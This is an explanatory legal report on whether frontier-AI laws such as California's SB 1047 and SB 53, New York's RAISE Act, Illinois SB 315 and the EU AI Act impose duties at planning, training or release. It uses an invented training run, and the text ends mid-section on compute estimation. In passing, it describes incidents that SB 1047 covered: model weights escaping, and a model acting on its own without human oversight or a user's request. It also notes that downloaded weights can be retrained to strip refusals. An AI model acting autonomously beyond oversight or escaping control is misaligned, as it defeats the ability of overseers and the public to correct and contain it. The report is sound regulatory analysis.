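# Legal obligations triggered by training a frontier model versus by releasing it

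## The stages of a model's life and the points at which a law can act

A frontier AI model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Building one takes months of computation on tens of thousands of chips. Afterwards the company may sell access to the public, share the model with a few customers, or keep it to itself. Since 2024 lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and elsewhere have passed bills aimed at the companies that build these models. Each bill needs a trigger, the event that makes a legal duty begin.

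Some legal texts set the trigger at the start of training or earlier, while others set it at release, when people outside the company first get access to the model. The choice shifts the duty by a few months if the model goes on sale soon after training ends, but it can determine whether the duty exists at all if the company never releases the model.

### From the plan to the published weights

The developer first plans the training run, deciding how large the model will be, what data it will learn from, and how many chips to use and for how long. No model exists yet to test or to cause harm. But the developer already knows roughly how much computation the run will take, because that follows from the hardware and the schedule. A law can act this early because computation is the main thing anyone can forecast about a future model with some confidence.

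The large pre-training run turns the plan into a model, which is a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. The weights start out more or less random. As the chips process text, and often images and sound, the model predicts the next fragment and the software adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and many other things that nobody planned. The developer can save and test a working copy partway through, so a usable model may exist well before the run ends.

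Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. The laws count the total.)

Next, in post-training, the developer makes the raw model useful by training it to follow instructions, to refuse some requests, and to solve problems by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. Post-training has no set end, since a developer can do another round on a model it finished last year. California's SB 53 accounts for this in its definition of a frontier model, which adds the computation for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to that of the original run, according to the full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York and Illinois use the same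 rule.

Throughout these stages, the developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test what the model can do and whether it behaves in alarming ways.

Internal use is a different activity, though the two look alike from outside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively within the developing organization", where it performs tasks and generates value. The paper's examples include writing the company's code and speeding up its research on the next model. The internal version may also have fewer safeguards than the one customers get, and broader permissions, such as the ability to change code or start new training runs.

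A developer may give selected partners access to a model before anyone else. In California and New York, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software, unless the primary purpose of the access is developing or evaluating the model. Giving a security firm access to test the model for the developer therefore does not trigger the duties tied to deployment, but giving the same firm access to serve its own clients does. Illinois has a slightly wider exception that also covers "researching" the model.

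Most people use "release" to mean public access through a service. Users reach the model through a website or an app, or call it from their own software, but the weights stay on machines the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, change the model quickly, or switch it off.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and train it further, including to remove its refusals. The developer cannot recall the copies, so a legal order to withdraw the model, which could work against a hosted service, would leave every downloaded copy running.

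Few models pass through these stages in strict sequence. A developer can test a model while training it, give its own engineers an early copy before post-training ends, and keep training a model that millions of people already use. Kwon and Casper expect a model in internal use to change more continuously than a public one, because no outside customers depend on a stable version. Anyone drafting a statute around "development" or "deployment" has to choose a definite point in this overlapping process, mostly through how the statute defines those terms.

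### An invented developer and its training run

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 50,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do this arithmetic. Each can perform 10^15 FLOP per second. Assume 40% utilisation, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

- Speed of the whole cluster: 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
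- Output per day: 2 × 10^19 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Total over 90 days: about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Cost: 50,000 accelerators × 24 hours × 90 days = 108 million accelerator-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $216 million.

The dollar figure covers only computation and leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. It is still useful because SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, set a cost threshold as well as a computation threshold.

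A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law covers a model or presumes that it is covered. The example run exceeds three of these thresholds.

| Point in the run | Total so far | Legal meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|
| About 83 minutes | 10^23 FLOP | European Commission's mark for a general-purpose AI model |
| Day 6 | 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption that the model belongs to the systemic-risk class, which carries the heaviest duties |
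| Day 58 | 10^26 FLOP | Frontier model in California, New York and Illinois |
| Day 90 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | None; the run ends |

In this example, the training run crosses the American line 52 days after the EU line, which is ten times lower. Whether it reaches the American line at all depends partly on utilisation. Below about 26%, the same chips would not reach 10^26 in the same 90 days. Ending pre-training early might not keep the developer under that line, because post-training counts too. Had the developer stopped pre-training after 50 days, at about 8.6 × 10^25, and then used the same cluster for eight more days of reinforcement learning, it would still have crossed the American line.

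Lawmakers rely heavily on a compute threshold, crude as it is, largely because a company can estimate its compute in advance from the chips it orders and how long it plans to run them. It cannot test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. SB 53 orders California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. In doing so, the department must consider how far a company can tell, before it begins to train or deploy, whether the law will cover it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

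The three state laws also apply most of their heavier duties only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A start-up with little revenue could spend $216 million of investors' money on computation and still fall below that threshold.

### Three questions that a single word can hide

The question of whether a law regulates training or release combines three separate questions: whom the law covers, when each of its duties begins, and what kind of duty each one is.

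SB 53 can cover a developer from the start of training, but it doesn't require a transparency report until release. Its definition of a "frontier developer" includes a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and who has used, "or intends to use", computation above the threshold. On that wording, the example developer comes under the law on day 1, fifty-seven days before its run reaches 10^26. The transparency report, a public document on the model's intended uses and restrictions, is due only "before, or concurrently with" deployment. If the developer releases the model on day 200, the report is due by that day, and if it never releases the model, the report is never due.

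Other duties in SB 53 do not depend on release. A frontier developer must report certain serious incidents whether or not the model involved is public, and a large frontier developer must send the state periodic summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Whether SB 53 counts as a release law therefore depends on which duty is being considered.

Small differences in wording can change when a law starts to apply. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using computing power above the threshold. It omits the California law's words about intention, so on a strict reading the example developer might not be covered until day 58. However, "initiates" suggests that the law applies earlier, because the developer starts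 training about two months before the model qualifies as a frontier model.

Under the EU AI Act, the company that puts a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model on the EU market is its "provider" and owes the duties. But the European Commission interprets those duties as starting when pre-training begins, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act.

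That leaves the kind of duty, of which these laws and bills use five.

- A precondition is something the developer must have in place before it may begin an activity. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* provides that no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The items that the statute lists for this statement concern the company, its owners and its contact persons. They do not include the model's abilities.
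- A notice informs the authorities that something has happened or soon will. In the EU a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it reaches 10^25 FLOP or can reasonably foresee doing so. The example developer could foresee it at the planning stage, so its two weeks would probably run out before day 6. A notice does not by itself stop anything.
- A gate blocks the next step until the model meets some standard or an authority approves. Drug approval in the United States is the familiar case: a company cannot sell a new medicine until the regulator agrees. The Californian, New York and Illinois laws set no safety standard that a model must meet before release. They do, however, require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. A developer that promises in its framework not to release a model above some level of risk has therefore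 built a gate for itself. It can also rebuild it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- A report is an account that the developer owes at or after an event. SB 53's transparency report is one, and so is its incident report, which a developer must file within 15 days of discovering the incident.
- A continuing duty lasts as long as the situation does. Complying with the published framework is the main American example. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from theft.

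The kind of duty a law imposes can matter more to a developer than when it applies. New York requires a filing before training, but the developer only has to submit a form and pay a share of the regulator's running expenses. A law that could block release would apply months later, but it could leave the developer unable to sell a $216 million model.

### The main laws and bills in December 2026

Three American states now have frontier-model laws of broadly similar design. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of changes, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the replacement text that will apply, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI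 Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes these three laws alongside a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, is still a bill. So is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The other federal attempts to override state AI laws have come from an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). California may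 also go further. On 18 November 2026 it published non-binding recommendations for new safety legislation (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

| Law or bill | Status | Dates | Stage at which it first acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Passed and vetoed in 2024 | Before the first training run |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Duties from 2 August 2025; full enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 | Planning, once the developer can foresee passing 10^25 FLOP |
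| California SB 53 | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; effective 1 January 2026 | Start of training for coverage; release for the transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 | Before development in the state, for large developers (a filing) |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed 6 July 2026; effective 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Before development in the state, for large developers (a filing) |
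| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill, not enacted | Introduced 29 September 2025 | Release outside the company, on Kwon and Casper's reading of its enforcement provisions |

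## Safety duties before the first training run: SB 1047

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed more duties before training than any of the three state laws that followed it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature amended it ten times and passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The enrolled text, the final version sent to the governor, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It is still worth reading closely because it spells out what a company can owe the public for a model that has not been built.

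The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other similarly grave harms. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

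### Which models the bill covered

A model counted as a covered model if training it took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. The developer estimated the cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on new data. The thresholds for fine-tuning were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, and the company that did the fine-tuning took on a developer's duties.

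From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two computation figures every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation.

Because of the cost test, a model could fall outside the bill if chips got cheaper. If the price of an accelerator-hour fell from $2 to below about 93 cents, the hypothetical developer's run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would not apply to it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a June 2024 hearing, says that lawmakers might then have to change the threshold themselves. It also says that the most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of the computation needed to fall under the bill, so SB 1047 probably covered no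 existing model when the committee considered it.

The definition covers a model that somebody has "trained", but the first duties fall due before training begins, so a developer had to apply the definition to its own plan. The bill fixed the price of computation at the start of training so that a company could work out the cost in advance. It had no rule for a run that starts small and grows. If the invented developer had planned to stop after 50 days and then carried on for another eight, its model would have met the definition partway through a run for which the developer had prepared nothing, and a court would have had to decide whether that broke the law.

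### What had to be ready before training began

Section 22603(a) lists eight things that a developer had to do before it began "to initially train" a covered model.

First, the developer needed reasonable administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections against unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe modification of it after training. The protections had to suit the risk, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who pursue a target over a long period. It makes sense to place this duty before training, because a thief could take a partly trained copy.

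The second item is the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

The third, the safety and security protocol, is the core of the bill. In this written document, the developer had to set out how it would manage the risks of building and running the model. The protocol had to describe protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its requirements had to be stated objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. It had to identify a testing procedure and explain how the tests allowed for changes after training, such as someone removing the model's refusals or connecting it to new tools. The tests also had to address the chance that the model could help create another dangerous model. Finally, the protocol had to state when the developer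 would shut everything down and how the company could amend the protocol.

The bill's definition of the protocol required it to make compliance a condition of training, operating or possessing the model and of giving outsiders access to it. The fourth item obliged the developer to implement the protocol as written, so breaking its own rules would violate state law. The developer also had to designate senior staff to answer for compliance by employees and contractors.

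The developer also had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol, with a record of every revision, for as long as the model was available plus five years. It had to review the protocol every year in light of the model's abilities and industry best practice.

The seventh item required the developer to publish the protocol conspicuously and send the same version to the Attorney General. The developer could redact passages only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that the law already treats as confidential. The Attorney General could demand the full text, which the bill exempted from public-records requests. After a material change, the developer had 30 days to publish the new version. Because publication had to come before training, anyone who read a company's first protocol would have learned that the company planned to train a model above the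 bill's threshold.

The eighth item is a catch-all: reasonable care to take other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

Some of these items cannot be completed before training, such as the annual review of a protocol that has only just taken effect. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill, sensibly describes the whole list as duties "prior to and during training".

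A developer could have met all eight preconditions in section 22603(a) without anyone's permission. It had to send the Attorney General its protocol, but it could have started the training run the same day without waiting for an answer. The bill did not prescribe particular tests, a level of security or a method of shutdown. The Assembly committee stressed that the bill did not set up a licensing regime, and that is true of the enrolled text.

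### What could wait until use or release

Section 22603(b) sets out a second group of duties, which apply before a developer makes the model available for commercial, public, or foreseeably public use, or uses it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation, or compliance with state or federal law. The duties would apply even if only the developer's own engineers used the model, for example to write the company's software.

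By that point the developer has a model to examine, and the duties change accordingly. It had to:

- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
- record its tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure;
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place;
- take reasonable care to make sure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, back to the model.

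Section 22603(c) contains the one outright prohibition on what developers could do with a model. A developer could not use a covered model for anything beyond training and evaluation, or make it available, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The section-by-section summary explains an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which is circular but matches how courts already reason about negligence. The developer would judge the risk first, and the Attorney General could challenge that judgement in court.

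The enrolled text has no matching ban on training. A developer that had met all eight preconditions could train a model that turned out to be dangerous, keep it on its servers and continue testing it. The developer would violate the prohibition only if it put the model to use or made it available to others.

Under the bill, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026 and publish a redacted version of the audit report. Within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, it had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and another each year the model stayed in commercial or public use. It had to report any safety incident within 72 hours. Incidents included the theft or escape of the weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased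 the risk of a critical harm. This reporting duty could arise during training, because the weights of an unfinished model can be stolen.

### From predicting safety to taking reasonable care

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the bill's text of 20 March 2024, which required a developer to assess before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model, once trained, would have a hazardous capability, the bill's earlier term for an ability that would make a critical harm significantly easier to cause. It also had to rule out the model coming close to having one, after leaving a margin for safety and allowing for later modification. The developer then had to certify its conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model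 Division.

Under the California Legislature's text of 16 April, reaching such a conclusion about an untrained model required comparing it with an existing one. A developer could do so if the planned model would perform worse on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be harmless, and would have no greater general capability. A company catching up with its rivals could use this comparison, but a company at the frontier hardly ever could, because it trains new models to beat every existing one.

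A developer that could not make the determination could still train, but only after adopting the cybersecurity measures, the shutdown capability and the protocol. It also had to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This duty was the closest SB 1047 came to banning a training run, and it does not appear in the enrolled text.

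The April text made the determination optional by changing "shall" to "may", and renamed it the "limited duty exemption". A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith could correct the mistake by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and shutting down the model until the developer complied. By June the drafters had also softened the standard from reasonably excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability to giving "reasonable assurance" that the model had none.

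The Assembly committee then proposed to abolish the exemption. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and argued that developers had to test a model to claim the exemption but could not train the model until they had claimed it. The Chamber overstated the problem, because under the April text a developer without the exemption could adopt the safeguards and train the model. But the objection does hold against the duty to refrain from training, which required a forecast of what an unbuilt model would be able to do. Whether anyone can make that forecast reliably is still in dispute. The committee also reasoned that, since the bill assumed models above a certain size are inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely.

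The committee's amendments kept the phrase "reasonable assurance" but applied it to the developer's protocol, which now had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. The committee also replaced a requirement that developers "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model with a plain prohibition, because staff worried that "refrain" only required a company to try its best. The June proposal went further than the final bill in one respect. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model, whereas the enrolled bill requires only an annual audit.

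The last change came in August, and the California Legislature's version of 22 August already uses the standard of "reasonable care". A company that took every sensible precaution and still produced a dangerous model might have broken a promise of reasonable assurance, but not a duty of reasonable care, which concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result. Under the enrolled text, courts would consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The comparison with other developers has a weakness, because a poor protocol would look normal if every company's protocol were poor. Perhaps for that reason, the bill made all four factors "relevant but not conclusive".

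### Full shutdown

Under the enrolled text, a full shutdown means stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every covered model and "covered model derivative" that the developer controls. Derivatives include unmodified copies, copies that have been modified or combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less computation than it takes to create a new covered model. For a company with a popular product, a full shutdown would stop the current training run, the copy its engineers use and the service its customers pay for.

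Read literally, SB 1047's definition of derivatives includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly all the customised versions that companies make. This looks like a drafting error, because the section-by-section summary treats any modified version as a derivative.

The bill would have required a developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to describe in its protocol the conditions in which it would do so. It gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly, so the Attorney General would have had to ask a court for an injunction. The April text expressly allowed courts to order a full shutdown or the deletion of the model and its weights. The final definition of a full shutdown covers only operation, so a developer could have stopped a model and kept its weights.

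If a power company or a hospital network relied on the model, switching it off could cause harm. The bill therefore required a developer carrying out a shutdown to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The term covered systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. This risk did not exempt the developer from the shutdown requirement. A developer might warn these customers or move them to an older model before stopping the dangerous one.

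The phrase "controlled by a developer" resulted from a dispute over open weights. In the April version, a full shutdown covered all copies and derivatives on every computer within a person's custody, control or possession. Open-source developers feared that they would have to build a remote off-switch into any model they published or stop publishing. By June the drafters had excluded copies that people held under certain standard licences, but the Chamber of Commerce found the exclusion hard to interpret and inadequate. The Assembly committee simplified the definition so that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs the model. The committee's draft applied the developer-control limit only to derivatives, while the enrolled text also applies it to the covered model itself.

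Once a developer has published a model's weights, its shutdown duty would still cover its own copies but not those on other people's machines. This makes the decision to publish more important, because the developer must assess the model and respect the ban on unreasonable risk before releasing the weights, and has no effective way to act afterwards.

The bill placed a parallel duty on companies that rent out large computing clusters. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines connected by networks faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, and usable for training AI. When a customer used enough computing power there to train a covered model, the operator had to have procedures for:

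- recording who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for;
- assessing whether it intended to train a covered model, and checking again before each later use on that scale;
- logging the internet addresses and times of access, and keeping records for seven years for the Attorney General to inspect;
- promptly shutting down any resources that the customer was using to train or run its models.

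Because of the last item, the shutdown rule covers some uses of published weights. If a customer ran a downloaded model on a large rented cluster, the cluster's operator had to be able to shut the model down, even though its original developer did not.

### The invented developer under the bill

Suppose Newsom had signed the bill and the hypothetical developer had begun its 90-day training run on 1 March 2026. The planned run, at 1.6 × 10^26 operations and $216 million, exceeds both the compute threshold and the $100 million cost threshold, even after adjusting the latter for a year's inflation. The developer's own engineers start using the finished model on day 120, and the developer releases it to the public on day 200.

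| Date | Event | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| By 28 February 2026 | Last day before training | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability and protocol in place; senior staff designated; redacted protocol published and sent to the Attorney General |
| 1 March (day 1) | Training begins | From here on, report any safety incident within 72 hours |
| 27 April (day 58) | Run passes 10^26 operations | Nothing new |
| 29 May (day 90) | Run ends | Nothing new while the developer only tests the model |
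| By 28 June (day 120) | Engineers start using the model for company work | Risk assessment, test records, safeguards and traceability complete; no use at all if the risk is unreasonable |
| By 28 July (day 150) | 30 days after first use | Signed statement of compliance to the Attorney General |
| By 16 September (day 200) | Public release | The same checks and the same ban, now for release |
| Every year | | Independent audit, review of the protocol, re-evaluation of safeguards, statement of compliance |

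The developer had to foresee before day 1 that the run would pass 10^26 operations, so the day on which it does has no legal effect. If the developer rents its chips, the bill's rules for clusters probably do not apply. The 50,000 accelerators have a combined theoretical speed of 5 × 10^19 operations per second, half the bill's threshold of 10^20. The operator would have duties only if high-speed links joined those chips to at least 50,000 more like them. A company could therefore train a covered model on a cluster below the threshold by taking longer.

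SB 1047 caps a developer's fine at a percentage of the cost of the computation used for training: 10% for a first violation and 30% for each later one. If that computation cost $216 million, the fine could be up to $21.6 million for a first violation and $64.8 million for each later one. A first violation and two later ones could bring fines of up to $151.2 million, or 70% of the computing cost.

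The Attorney General could seek these fines only for violations from January 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. If the developer trained the model without ever writing a protocol and nothing went wrong, it would owe no fine, although the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to comply. If its poor security let a thief copy the weights, the fine could reach $21.6 million even if the thief never used them, because a court could well treat stolen weights as misappropriated property. The text is unclear on how to calculate the fine if a court halts a run halfway, when the developer has spent only part of the $216 million.

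Cluster operators faced much smaller fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. The Attorney General could also sue any violator for damages, including punitive damages. After a catastrophe that caused $500 million of harm, damages would matter far more than the fine.

### Anthropic's objection to enforcement before harm

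The condition that limits fines to cases of harm or imminent danger was added late. Under the April text, the Attorney General could seek 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding only labour, even if no one had been harmed. The hypothetical developer would have risked a fine of at least $21.6 million by failing to write a protocol. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, objected to this approach. Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, set out the company's terms in a letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on 23 July (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

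Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature replaced "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with a deterrence model. Companies would then take safety seriously because they would have to pay if their neglect led to a catastrophe, and the state would not police whether they followed detailed rules. Anthropic was particularly worried about the Frontier Model Division. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company thought the division's prescriptive guidance, backed by penalties before any harm, was too inflexible for a technology at such an early stage.

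The legislature addressed much of this criticism in August. It dropped the Frontier Model Division from the bill and gave a smaller set of tasks to the Government Operations Agency. Developers only had to "consider" the agency's safety guidance, but the agency could still write binding rules for audits. Fines now applied only where there was harm or imminent danger. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

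The amendments did not remove enforcement before harm, and in one respect they made it easier. In the April text, courts could grant injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but could impose fines without that condition. The enrolled text restricts fines and lists injunctions with no condition attached. In a second letter, in August, Anthropic (2024) noted that the Attorney General could still use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before anything had gone wrong. It called this substantially narrower than the earlier scheme but still a possible route to overreach. It also complained that the legislature had left other provisions unchanged, including the rules for cloud companies and the short deadlines for reporting incidents.

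Injunctions kept the duties before training from becoming mere advice. If the state could act only after a disaster, a missing protocol would serve mainly as evidence of negligence in a lawsuit. With injunctions, the Attorney General could go to court as soon as it became clear that a company had started training without publishing one. Even so, a company could train without a protocol, wait for the court order and then comply, at no cost beyond its legal fees. Anthropic's approach relies on companies fearing a liability they may never face. That is reasonable for a rich company with a reputation to protect, but it works less well for a start-up that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe.

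### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so applying strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

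The first objection describes the bill accurately. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the computation threshold from 2027, but the $100 million floor would have kept cheap models out however dangerous they became. This would have been a good argument for a broader bill, but it is an odd reason for a veto, since a law that misses some dangerous models is still better than no law at catching the others.

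The second objection is stronger against section 22603(a), which required the same preparations for every covered model whatever its purpose, than against the ban on use and release. The ban applied only where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or harm on a similar scale. Newsom did not object to the timing of the duties, but his preferred tests all concern how people use a system, and before training nobody knows who will use a general-purpose model or for what. A law built on those tests could not impose much on the developer before release. A critic of the veto argued on the blog thezvi that lawmakers either make sure developers build such systems safely or let them build unsafe ones and then restrict uses, with no way to enforce the restrictions on users, let alone on the systems.

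On the day of the veto, Wiener said in a social media post quoted by Legal Dive that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", with Congress paralysed on technology regulation. GZERO Media reports that he also called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. The following year he introduced SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed. SB 53 kept the requirement to publish a safety document but left out the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

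## Notice to the authorities when a training run is planned

The European Union requires far less of a developer before training starts than SB 1047 would have, but its rule is in force. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, a company that plans to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP and supply it in the EU must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of knowing that the run will be that large. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable.

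### From 10^25 FLOP to "systemic risk"

Article 51 of the Act classes a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Systemic risks, such as risks to public health or security, are those linked to such capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market and spread through the many products built on one model.

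Because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless shown otherwise. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class, because classification depends on capabilities and computation is only evidence of them. The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks to it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that it adopts itself.

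Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). The first case is simple to apply, because the developer only has to notice when its running total passes 10^25. The second, which applies before the model meets the condition, is harder because the text leaves open who has to know that it will and how certain that person has to be.

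### When a developer "knows" how large a run will be

The Act explains the reasons for early notice in a recital, one of the non-binding introductory paragraphs that set out a law's reasons. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning and companies allocate the computing resources upfront, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, anticipate what is coming to market and start talking to the developer. According to the recital, this is especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because remedies are harder to apply after release.

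The recital refers only to knowing before training is *completed*. The European Commission goes further in paragraph 31 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025 to explain how it reads the Act. Companies plan their runs and reserve their chips before the large pre-training run *starts*, so the Commission thinks they should also estimate the total training compute before then. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the two-week notice period begins.

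The guidelines also lower the standard of certainty, so a notice may be due once the provider "can reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. For example, a developer that has booked its chips but has not secured the money for the last third of a run may not know whether the run will finish. Under the Commission's test it should probably notify anyway, since a third of the planned computation may already be enough to pass the threshold.

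The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that disagrees risks losing in court. The Commission also has the better argument. Any training run can fail, so if "known" meant certain, a developer could not know that a run would cross the threshold until it did. The phrase "will be met" would then add nothing to Article 52.

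The duty to notify falls on a "provider", and whether a developer that never sells its model counts as one depends on what it means to place a model on the market. When the rules took effect, the Commission expected a notice within two weeks of 2 August 2025 from anyone who had trained, was training or was planning to train a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market".

### What the notice contains

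Article 52 requires the provider to send the information needed to show that the model has met the requirement. If the notice is based on the compute threshold, the European Commission asks in particular for the estimated computation in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations.

The hypothetical developer would write "1.6 × 10^26 FLOP" and explain its assumptions about chips, days and utilisation, which could fit on one page. The notice does not have to include a safety plan, test results or a statement of the model's purpose, although other parts of the Act require the provider to assess risks and keep documentation. SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a Sorbonne University repost of the Commission's announcement, mentions that the AI Office has practical guidance on how to notify.

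### Counting the computation

Providers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions. The European Commission describes two approaches.

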